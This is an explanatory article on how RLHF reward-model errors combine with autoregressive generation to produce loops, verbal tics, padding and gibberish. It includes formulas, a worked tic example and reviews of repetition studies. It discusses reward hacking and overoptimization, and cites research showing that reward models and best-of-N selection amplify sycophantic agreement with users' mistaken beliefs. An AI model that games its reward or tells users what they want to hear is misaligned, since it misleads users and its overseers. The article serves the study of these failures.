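# How reward-model errors and autoregressive generation produce degenerate text

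## How a learned reward shapes generated text

Large language models are neural networks that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers first train one on a large body of existing writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people like. Much of this further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a separate model learns from their choices to give responses a numerical score, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. Lambert (2025) calls RLHF an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

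The reward model, which scores responses, only approximates what people want. Some responses score well despite defects such as stock phrases, padding, repeated sentences or even strings of symbols. A language model also takes its own output as input while it writes, so a defect early in a response can make the same defect more likely later. Together, these effects can produce anything from harmless overuse of a word to output that repeats one word endlessly.

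### Writing one token at a time

Language models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the longer text. The name for this procedure is autoregressive generation. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the response y, then the probability of the whole response is a product:

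π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Everything to its right is context, which from the second factor onwards includes the model's own output. This dependence is called self-conditioning, and coherent text requires it. Without it, a model writing a story could not keep the heroine's name the same from one line to the next. Self-conditioning becomes self-reinforcement when each occurrence of a pattern raises the chance of another. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe scanned documents, describes the extreme case, in which a token's probability rises with every repetition until the token dominates the distribution and the model repeats it indefinitely.

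*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) describes autoregressive generation in reinforcement learning terms. The language model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Each action is a token, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each new state is just the previous one with the chosen token added, so the policy's earlier choices shape the states in which it later acts.

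### From comparisons to a score

People find it hard to put consistent numbers on prose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to pretrained language models, ran into this in their first trials and asked labellers to pick the best of four responses instead. Most later work uses pairs. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a hidden strength r and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

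P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. As Lambert notes, adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

The reward model itself usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. Then they adjust the whole network on labelled pairs, with y_w the response that won and y_l the one that lost, so as to minimize

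loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.13 when the winning response scores two points higher than the losing one, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the winner scores two points lower. The formula does not account for why a response won. If longer answers won more often in the data, giving higher scores to longer answers lowers the loss, and the same is true of cheerful openings or bulleted lists.

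The labels are noisy too. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of comparisons on one summarization task. Their summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked the copies, perhaps because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model may have predicted their choices quite well, and the fault lay in the labellers' shortcut.

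### Training the policy on the score

Once the reward model exists, the policy generates responses to a stock of prompts (these responses are called rollouts), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high scores more common. The standard objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average score of the policy's own rollouts, and the second is the KL penalty. The reference model π_ref is normally the policy after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example responses). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average over the policy's rollouts of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). A rollout that is ten times more likely under the policy than under the reference model adds 2.3β to the penalty, while one whose probability has not changed adds nothing. The weight β therefore sets how much extra reward is needed to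 offset a given departure from the reference model. The exact solution to this objective is a reweighted copy of the reference model, but it can't be computed directly except for very short text.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the output and to hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, they also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked labellers to judge only style. According to Lambert, it remains the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters among the signs that optimization has gone wrong.

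Developers have several ways to carry out this training.

*Proximal policy optimization (PPO)* raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected, lowers the probability of tokens that led to less, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected reward. It is often as large as the policy, and developers have to train it alongside the policy.

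*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization (GRPO)*, which doesn't use a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, every token gets the same advantage, so training reinforces an odd phrase in a good answer as much as the rest of the answer.

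*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a policy on ranked pairs without a separate reward model or fresh rollouts. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy, using β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the score of a response.

*A language model as judge* can replace the human labellers or the reward model, either by choosing between responses or by grading them against a written rubric. This costs far less than human labour, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training signal then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

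For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and the reward then depends only on whether the answer is right. This check does not score the wording of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### Reward hacking and degenerate artifacts

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy used in its place during training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise the proxy while the true objective falls. Overoptimization is the version that develops over a training run. Quality first rises with the reward model's score, then falls while the score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher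 scores on new prompts too, but those higher scores no longer correspond to better quality.

A learned reward will almost certainly differ from human preferences on some responses, because there are so many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size Chaudhari and colleagues cite for the LLaMA models, there are more than 10⁹⁰ possible responses of twenty tokens. Ziegler and colleagues fitted their reward models to 5,000 comparisons for style and 60,000 for summaries. For all other responses, the score is an extrapolation, and training pushes the language model toward responses with high scores.

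A degenerate artifact is a recurring defect in generated text that serves no purpose for the reader. The samples below are invented answers to the question of how to keep basil alive indoors.

| Kind | Defect | Invented sample |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The same text or step returns and the response does not move on | "Water it when the soil is dry. Check the soil each morning. Water it when the soil is dry. Check the soil each morning. Water it when" |
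| Verbal tic or template | A word, phrase or construction appears far more often than its context calls for | "Basil isn't just a herb, it's a commitment. Watering isn't just a chore, it's a rhythm." |
| Padding | Sentences add length and no information | "Many people wonder about keeping basil indoors. There are several factors to consider, and the right approach depends on your situation." |
| Gibberish | Tokens have no meaning where they stand | "Put the pot by a bright +# lumenwise of window ;; the before noon." |

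Loops are the easiest form of degenerate text to measure. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on repetition in language models shrunk by pruning, measures them by the share of a text that its most dominant short phrase takes up. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of generations when models wrote without a set topic, with repeated phrases averaging 186 characters. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's, so a single figure for all language models would be misleading.

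Tics are harder to identify because a phrase can be frequent without being a tic. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that technical terms often need repeating and that reassurance can suit a personal disclosure. They ask for a baseline of writing with a similar purpose and audience, and for repeated observations across comparable contexts, so a single "isn't just" in an answer about basil would not count as a tic.

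More than one kind of artifact can appear under the same reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small Qwen model on rubric-based rewards raised its phrase-repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray tokens appeared in its stories. One opening line had a clump of underscores and symbols where a length of time belonged. A different scheme, with a curriculum and pairwise rewards, lowered the repetition score to 7.52. Judge-based reward evidently does not have to increase repetition, and much depends on how developers construct it.

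### Two feedback paths

Within one response, feedback occurs through the context, not through changes to the model's weights. Once the text contains a pattern, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. The effect lasts only as long as the context, which in a conversation can extend beyond a single reply. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes experiments in which a yes or no placed in a model's own earlier turn shifts its answer to a different question.

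Over the course of training, weight updates create a feedback loop. If a few rollouts containing a certain phrase score slightly above the rest, the update makes the phrase more likely, so the next batch contains more of it and the reward has more occurrences to act on. Developers then often reuse rollouts as training examples. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* describes, a filter removes wrong answers and the model learns to imitate its remaining outputs. Because the filter checks only correctness, verbal tics in correct answers remain, and the model learns them even though nothing rewards them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) proposes that one odd word spread through the company's models this way.

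Repeated rounds of training can also weaken the KL penalty. In the iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, each round begins by making the current policy the new reference model, so the penalty no longer discourages habits learned in earlier rounds. But the same procedure also retrains the reward model on the policy's recent output, which can counteract those habits, since a reward model can learn to penalize a defect only if its training data contain it. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human labels on new samples as the policy changed. Labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time on one summarization task, but the extra collection made no clear difference on the style tasks.

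### Three claims that need separate evidence

Finding an artifact in a model's output does not establish its cause. Loops, for example, can arise without a reward model. *DharmaOCR* attributes them to several interacting causes, including ordinary next-token training, repetition patterns learned from the data, and decoding methods that favour the most probable tokens. An account that runs from reward-model error through generation to degenerate text therefore makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

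One possible explanation for a pattern in generated text is that the reward favours it. Researchers can test this without involving the policy by comparing the reward scores of paired responses that differ only in the pattern. A developer with access to training records can also compare the rewards for rollouts on the same prompt with and without a given word. That comparison is weaker because the rollouts also differ in other ways, and the word may merely occur alongside whatever raised the reward.

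To test whether generation sustains the pattern, researchers edit a frozen model's context and observe what it generates next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the more errors researchers planted in a model's record of earlier turns, the lower its accuracy was at turn 100. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, researchers instead try to disrupt a loop by replacing its first two tokens with likely alternatives, then let the model continue to see whether the loop still forms. Because the weights never change, neither experiment can show where a tendency came from.

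The claim that training compounds the effects of reward-model errors and autoregressive generation takes the most work to test. Researchers would need to train from the same starting model with and without the suspect reward or the reused rollouts. At several points during training, they would need to measure both how often the pattern appears and how much one occurrence raises the chance of the next. Frequency alone is not enough, since a steady reward would make the pattern more common even if occurrences had no effect on each other.

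Released models provide the most examples of degenerate text but allow the least experimental control, because outsiders see the output and rarely the reward, the rollouts or the intermediate versions. Wu and colleagues add that they cannot give a rate for users' complaints because they have no denominator, and that a model can change while keeping its name. In September 2026, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its release with a version meant to repeat itself less, and kept the same name.

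## The theory: how a small reward error becomes a frequent pattern

The solution to the KL-penalized objective is a reweighted copy of the reference model. We can use its weights to calculate how much a given reward error would change the text if training ran to completion. The same error has a far larger effect on a pattern that makes its own recurrence likely than on an equally common pattern that does not.

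### The optimum of the penalized objective

Fix a prompt x. Multiply the reference probability of every response by exp(r/β), and let Z(x) be the sum of these products. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

To see that this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting that into the training objective cancels π_ref and leaves

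E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The policy π now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π = π\*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior belief about text and exp(r/β) as evidence that updates it. They also show that without the KL penalty, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfectly accurate reward, so a loss of variety is not by itself a sign of reward error.

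The general name for this reweighting is exponential tilting. Comparing two responses removes Z:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 points of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by 2.7, and an extra 0.5 points multiplies them by 148, whether or not the extra reward is deserved. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this to systematic bias in human labels by comparing the optimal policies with and without the bias. However, tilting can only reweight responses that the reference model might already write, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out for bounded rewards.

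Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what tilting does to any yes-or-no feature of a response. Let m₁ be the reference model's average of exp(r/β) over responses with the feature, and m₀ the average over those without it. Their result is equivalent to

odds of the feature after tilting = odds before × m₁ / m₀

These are averages of exponentials, so the highest rewards dominate them. A few very high-scoring responses can make a feature more common even if responses with it usually score lower than responses without it.

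Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the predicted change on prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These results support the predicted direction of the change, but not its predicted size.

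### The optimum one token at a time

A language model chooses tokens, not whole responses. Let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might complete a partial response s. Adding up the tilted probabilities of those completions shows that s itself has probability π_ref(s) · W(s) / Z. Dividing this quantity for two successive partial responses gives the probability of the next token a:

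π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × W(s + a) / W(s)

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the same relation in the language of reinforcement learning:

β log( π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V\*(s + a) − V\*(s)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the token itself, and the value V\* is β times the logarithm of the same kind of average, counting only later rewards. A token with no reward of its own can therefore gain probability if it makes high-scoring text more likely later.

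The averaging gives rare, high-scoring completions a large weight. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response can open in two ways. After a safe opening, every completion scores 0.5, so W is 148. After a risky opening, 99% of the reference model's completions score 0 and 1% score 1, so W is 221. Tilting favours the risky opening, even though the reference model's completions of it average only 0.01, because the optimal policy also makes the rare high-scoring completion much more likely after that opening.

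Rafailov and colleagues also show that searching for the most probable text under an optimal policy is equivalent to searching for the text with the highest penalized reward. They tried this on a summarizer trained with DPO, using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Five beams raised the summarizer's win rate by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which they interpreted as a sign of overoptimization.

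### A worked example: a tic that invites another

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a reference model uses a verbal tic in 1% of sentences that follow a clean sentence and in 20% of sentences that follow one with the tic. In the long run, 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.80) ≈ 1.2% of its sentences have the tic. The reward model wrongly adds 0.2 for each sentence with the tic, and β is 0.1.

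Each tic multiplies a response's weight by exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.39. The calculation first applies this factor to every step that leads into a tic.

| Previous sentence → next sentence | Reference probability | Weighted value G | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean → clean | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.627 |
| Clean → tic | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.373 |
| Tic → clean | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.064 |
| Tic → tic | 0.20 | 1.478 | 0.936 |

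The weighted values are not probabilities, since the two that start from the same sentence no longer add up to 1. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove how to turn such a matrix into the optimal policy for long texts. Their theorem assumes that each step depends only on the one before and that the reward is a sum over steps. It uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue λ and the matching right eigenvector h:

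λ = ½ [ 0.990 + 1.478 + √( (0.990 − 1.478)² + 4 × 0.074 × 0.800 ) ] = 1.578

h(clean) = 1, h(tic) = (1.578 − 0.990) / 0.074 = 7.96

p(a → b) = G(a → b) · h(b) / ( λ · h(a) )

The last formula gives the right-hand column of the table. The policy now writes the tic after 37% of clean sentences and after 94% of sentences that contain it. The long-run share of sentences with the tic is 0.373 / (0.373 + 0.064), or about 85%.

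A tic that also starts in 1.2% of sentences but does not depend on the previous sentence would end up in only 8.5% of them, because its odds of 1 to 80 rise by the factor 7.39. Both tics have the same reward error and starting frequency, so self-reinforcement accounts for the whole difference between 8.5% and 85%.

The eigenvector shows where the difference comes from. A first tic's own bonus multiplies its odds by 7.39, and the tics it makes likely afterwards multiply them by another 7.96. The second factor is absent in the last sentence of a response, so the chance of a first tic there drops from 37% to 7%.

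Once a run of tics has begun, each further tic multiplies the run's reference probability by 0.20 and its reward weight by 7.39. The product is greater than 1, so longer runs carry more weight than shorter ones. With a smaller bonus the product falls below 1 and long runs stay rare, which makes the response to the bonus very uneven:

| Bonus per tic (β = 0.1) | Sentences with the tic, with self-reinforcement | Sentences with the tic, without it |
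|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.15 | 38% | 5.3% |
| 0.20 | 85% | 8.5% |
| 0.30 | 98% | 20% |

The self-reinforcing tic appears in half of all sentences at a bonus of 0.16, while the other tic becomes that frequent only at 0.44. A bonus of this size may not look like a large error. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward models to a standard deviation of 1 and used a β of 0.1 for one of their summarization tasks. On that scale, a bonus of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation.

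The table also applies to repeated rounds of training in which each round's optimum becomes the next reference model. Each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so four rounds with a bonus of 0.05 have the same effect as one round with a bonus of 0.20. The tic would rise from 1.2% of sentences to 2.8% after the first round, then to 8.3%, 38% and 85%. An evaluation after the first round would show only a small increase, and most of the growth would come in the last two rounds. This assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that nobody corrects the reward model between rounds.

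Whether training has strengthened the self-reinforcement depends on the measure. In the example, the gap between the chance of a tic after a tic and after a clean sentence widens from 19 percentage points to 56, but the ratio of the two chances falls from 20 to 2.5. The ratio of their odds stays at 24.75, because the bonus and the future value multiply both odds by the same amount. The optimum therefore makes the tic more frequent but, as measured by the odds ratio, leaves the dependence of one tic on the last unchanged.

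### Bonuses for every occurrence and bonuses paid once

Suppose instead that the reward model adds 0.2 once to any response containing the tic, however often the tic occurs. In a response of twenty sentences, the reference model uses the tic at least once 18% of the time. Tilting multiplies those odds by 7.39, which raises the share of responses with a tic to 62%. All such responses get the same bonus, so they still average 1.3 tics each. Across all responses, the share of sentences with the tic rises only from 1.2% to 4.2%. A bonus for every occurrence would raise it to 76% for responses of this length.

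If the reward error always lies between 0 and Δ, it can change the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β), compared with the optimal policy for the correct reward. The single bonus can therefore raise the tic's frequency by a factor of at most 7.39, to 9.1% of sentences, however much one tic raises the probability of another. If the bonus stopped after three occurrences, the limit would be a factor of about 400. With a bonus for each of twenty sentences, Δ is 4 and the limit exceeds 10¹⁷, which is too large to matter in practice.

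A bonus for every occurrence also favours longer responses. If the reference model has a 5% chance of ending a response after any given sentence, its responses average twenty sentences. In the example with self-reinforcement, each extra sentence multiplies the total weight by about 0.95 × 1.578 = 1.5. At the optimum, responses would nearly always reach the developer's length limit, so a reward error about a tic would also produce padding.

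### One score for many tokens

At the exact optimum, a token's probability rises only as much as its own reward and its effect on later text justify. Training has to estimate that effect from samples, and the reward model gives one score for the whole response. Working out how much each token contributed to that score is the credit assignment problem. Chaudhari and colleagues count such sparse feedback among the main limitations of RLHF. As Rafailov and colleagues describe PPO, the token that ends the response receives the reward model's score, while earlier tokens receive only a KL term.

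Suppose a model produces four rollouts on one mathematics question, two right and two wrong, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a right answer contains the aside "hmm, a sly little problem", the aside gets the same +1 as the step that solved the problem. On another question, the same aside may appear in a wrong answer and get a negative advantage. Over enough questions, the positive and negative advantages cancel if the aside is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

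The aside is often correlated with success. For example, it may be more common in slow, careful attempts, which succeed more often, so it gains probability along with them. A phrase can also become more likely by chance. Once a rollout has reached the right answer, its advantage is positive whatever phrase comes next, so the update strengthens whichever phrase the policy sampled. These effects cancel on average across all the phrases it could have sampled, but a training run follows only one sequence of samples. A phrase that gains probability early by chance can therefore keep gaining it from batch to batch. This is one proposed explanation for the odd repeated words in the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model.

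A single score does not always spread credit so badly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DPO scores a response as a whole and leaves the division among tokens implicit. Rafailov and colleagues examined this division in a small model trained to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit token rewards changed almost entirely at the two false details. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the evidence qualitative.

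### Errors with heavy tails

In the tic example, the KL penalty still penalizes every departure from the reference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify a kind of error for which that penalty can fall almost to zero. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if exp(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, Z(x) is infinite for every β, and the tilted optimum does not exist.

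Their theorem states that if the reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference model, then some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the reference model below any chosen level. The proof builds a policy that occasionally produces an extremely high-scoring response. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², so a reward above one million has probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). With a light tail, where the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the probability of a reward above one million to 10⁻⁵ would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

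The result applies to language models because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. It does not require the error to be independent of utility. If utility has a light tail, then as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, average utility ends up no higher than the reference model's, while average reward can grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that error and utility are independent and light-tailed, utility has no upper bound, and the reward has a continuous distribution. This result concerns average utility, so a harmless tic could still spread while the rest of the text improved. A tic also doesn't need a heavy tail to spread. In the worked example, the tail is light because the probability of a run falls exponentially, by a factor of five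 with each further tic.

The favourable result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent of response quality, which the researchers think is false for real reward models. If errors are large only for responses of middling quality, those responses get most of the very highest scores, even though every error is light-tailed and averages zero.

To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and also 16,000 texts from a chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were more ambiguous but still consistent with a light tail. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found no way to raise the average reward much with only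 a small KL divergence. Using its best string in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Sampling and a limited search cannot rule out rare extreme scores. No reward on a finite set of texts has a heavy tail, so the theorem applies only as an approximation. The researchers also doubt that ordinary training would produce the low-KL policies in their proof, because those are only one family of high-scoring policies. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. On this evidence, heavy tails could produce degenerate text, but they are not the most likely explanation for a common verbal tic.

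### Where real training departs from the theory

Real training usually stops short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task with a known reward, in which the model wrote positive continuations of book excerpts. They estimated the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their policy earned well below the best reward available at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the comparison required more samples than they could practically draw.

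The optimum can be very far from the reference model. In the tic example, the KL divergence between them is about 22 nats for a response of twenty sentences. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that picking the best of n samples approaches the tilted distribution in long texts if n grows as the exponential of the KL divergence. By that rule, matching the example would take about five billion candidate responses. Policy training can move further than selection because it changes the model as it goes, but the 85% figure still describes the optimum, which a short run might never get near.

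The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can then drive training towards a policy that produces only a few high-scoring outputs, even though the optimum is more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates excess concentration due to the optimum itself from that due to limited data, limited models and incomplete training. Repetitive output from a trained policy could come from either source, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

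*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the course of training when a checker sometimes rewards wrong answers. In this analysis, the share of bad answers goes to either zero or one if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty of any positive weight β, the share settles somewhere in between, although it can come very close to one as β shrinks.

Additive rewards are the simplest assumption in the tic example and the least realistic. Real rewards are rarely additive because a reward model scores the whole response, so one cheerful phrase may raise the score, a third may not change it and a tenth may lower it. Depending on how many repeats it takes for the score to start falling, the effect could be close to that of the single bonus, which leaves the tic in 4% of sentences, or the repeated bonus, which puts it in 76%. The only way to find out for a given reward model is to score texts with different numbers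 of repeats. The 1% and 20% in the example are also placeholders for quantities that researchers can measure in a frozen model.

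## Experiments on fixed models: how text already written steers what follows

Most experiments on self-reinforcement in frozen models use repeated phrases and sentences, which are easier to construct than verbal tics. They have found strong self-reinforcement, but also some loops that arise without it.

### Measuring self-reinforcement

In an early study of loops, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which was trained only to predict web text, without a reward model. They gave it the openings of web pages and let it write up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

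With the same model weights, the result depended on decoding, the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produced repetitive endings in 73.7% of texts, and beam search with 16 beams did so in 28.9%. Sampling from the full distribution reduced the rate to 0.2%, close to the 0.3% in human writing, but the sampled text was often incoherent. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have a noticeable probability, and once the software draws one, that token becomes context for everything after it.

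Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95%, the repetition rate was 0.4% and the text was about as predictable as human writing. Developers can also penalize tokens that have already appeared, but *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) notes that strong penalties damage formatting and fluency.

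Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token at every repetition.

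After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than the first time. The average probability kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off. This happened even with random strings. The probability rose faster for sentences that were likely from the start, reaching high values after only a few repetitions. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often.

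A small change in the probability of each token can greatly change the chance of repeating a whole sentence. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.90, sampling repeats the full sentence 35% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so 90% of the time. Greedy decoding can repeat the sentence at lower probabilities, as long as each repeated token is the most probable one.

The worked example assumed that the reference model's chance of producing another tic stayed at 20% however long the run had become. Measurements by Xu and colleagues suggest that a constant chance understates the effect of repetition for identical sentences, whose probability rises over the first several repetitions. A tic such as "isn't just a herb, it's a commitment" changes some of its words each time, so these measurements can't be used to estimate how likely it is to recur.

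*FOCUS & RePAIR* describes a similar 2026 test that used the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." The token probabilities again levelled off quickly, at values that made further repetition almost certain.

Feeding a model's output back into it can also cause repetition in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In many of these models, each pass receives the previous pass's estimate of the text, a technique also called self-conditioning. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening this feedback without retraining the model increased repetition. A common automatic measure of quality, how predictable the text is to another language model, improved as the text became more repetitive.

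### Proposed mechanisms

Copying from earlier text often helps a model predict what comes next. After "I love oranges. I love", for example, the earlier sentence is a strong clue that "oranges" comes next. Xu and colleagues suggest that loops occur when a model copies in this way where it should not.

Induction heads are one proposed mechanism for copying. They are part of a transformer network's attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. An induction head gives weight to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, which makes the same continuation more likely. Each repetition adds another matching example to the context. Researchers have also identified repetition neurons, individual units in the network's other layers that they associate with repetitive output.

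These mechanisms explain how a trained network copies, but how strongly it copies may depend on its training data. To test this, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the texts in each of five datasets by the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. They then split each dataset into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

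Li and colleagues also randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism during training, which substantially reduced repetition in the output. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the underlying text stayed the same. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary repetition of words and short phrases is enough to teach a model to loop. That would explain why models loop even though consecutive identical sentences are rare in training data, making up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia data that Xu and colleagues used.

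Training data may not fully explain why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared 17 existing models by starting each from two random tokens and repeatedly adding the most probable next token, while showing the model only the last two. Some models usually ended up repeating one token forever. The Pythia and GPT-Neo families were trained on the same large collection of text, yet Pythia models did this in 37–80% of trials and GPT-Neo models in at most 5%. Most models in both families were drawn to the line break, but GPT-Neo models moved off it again while Pythia models kept repeating it.

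The models were trained on the same text, so something else in their design or training must explain the difference. Vera Zúñiga does not identify it. The test is also weak evidence about normal use, because adding just nine tokens of context can change the result completely.

### How often reasoning models loop

Loops became less common as developers trained models to follow instructions. Li and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on instructions and responses with little repetition cut the share of repeated two-word sequences in its output from 48% to 15%. Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

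In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine such models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature T, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a token three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

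All nine models looped at temperature 0, and looping declined as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more. The rate was 76% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. Several of the models were made by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the responses of a larger "teacher". The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B.

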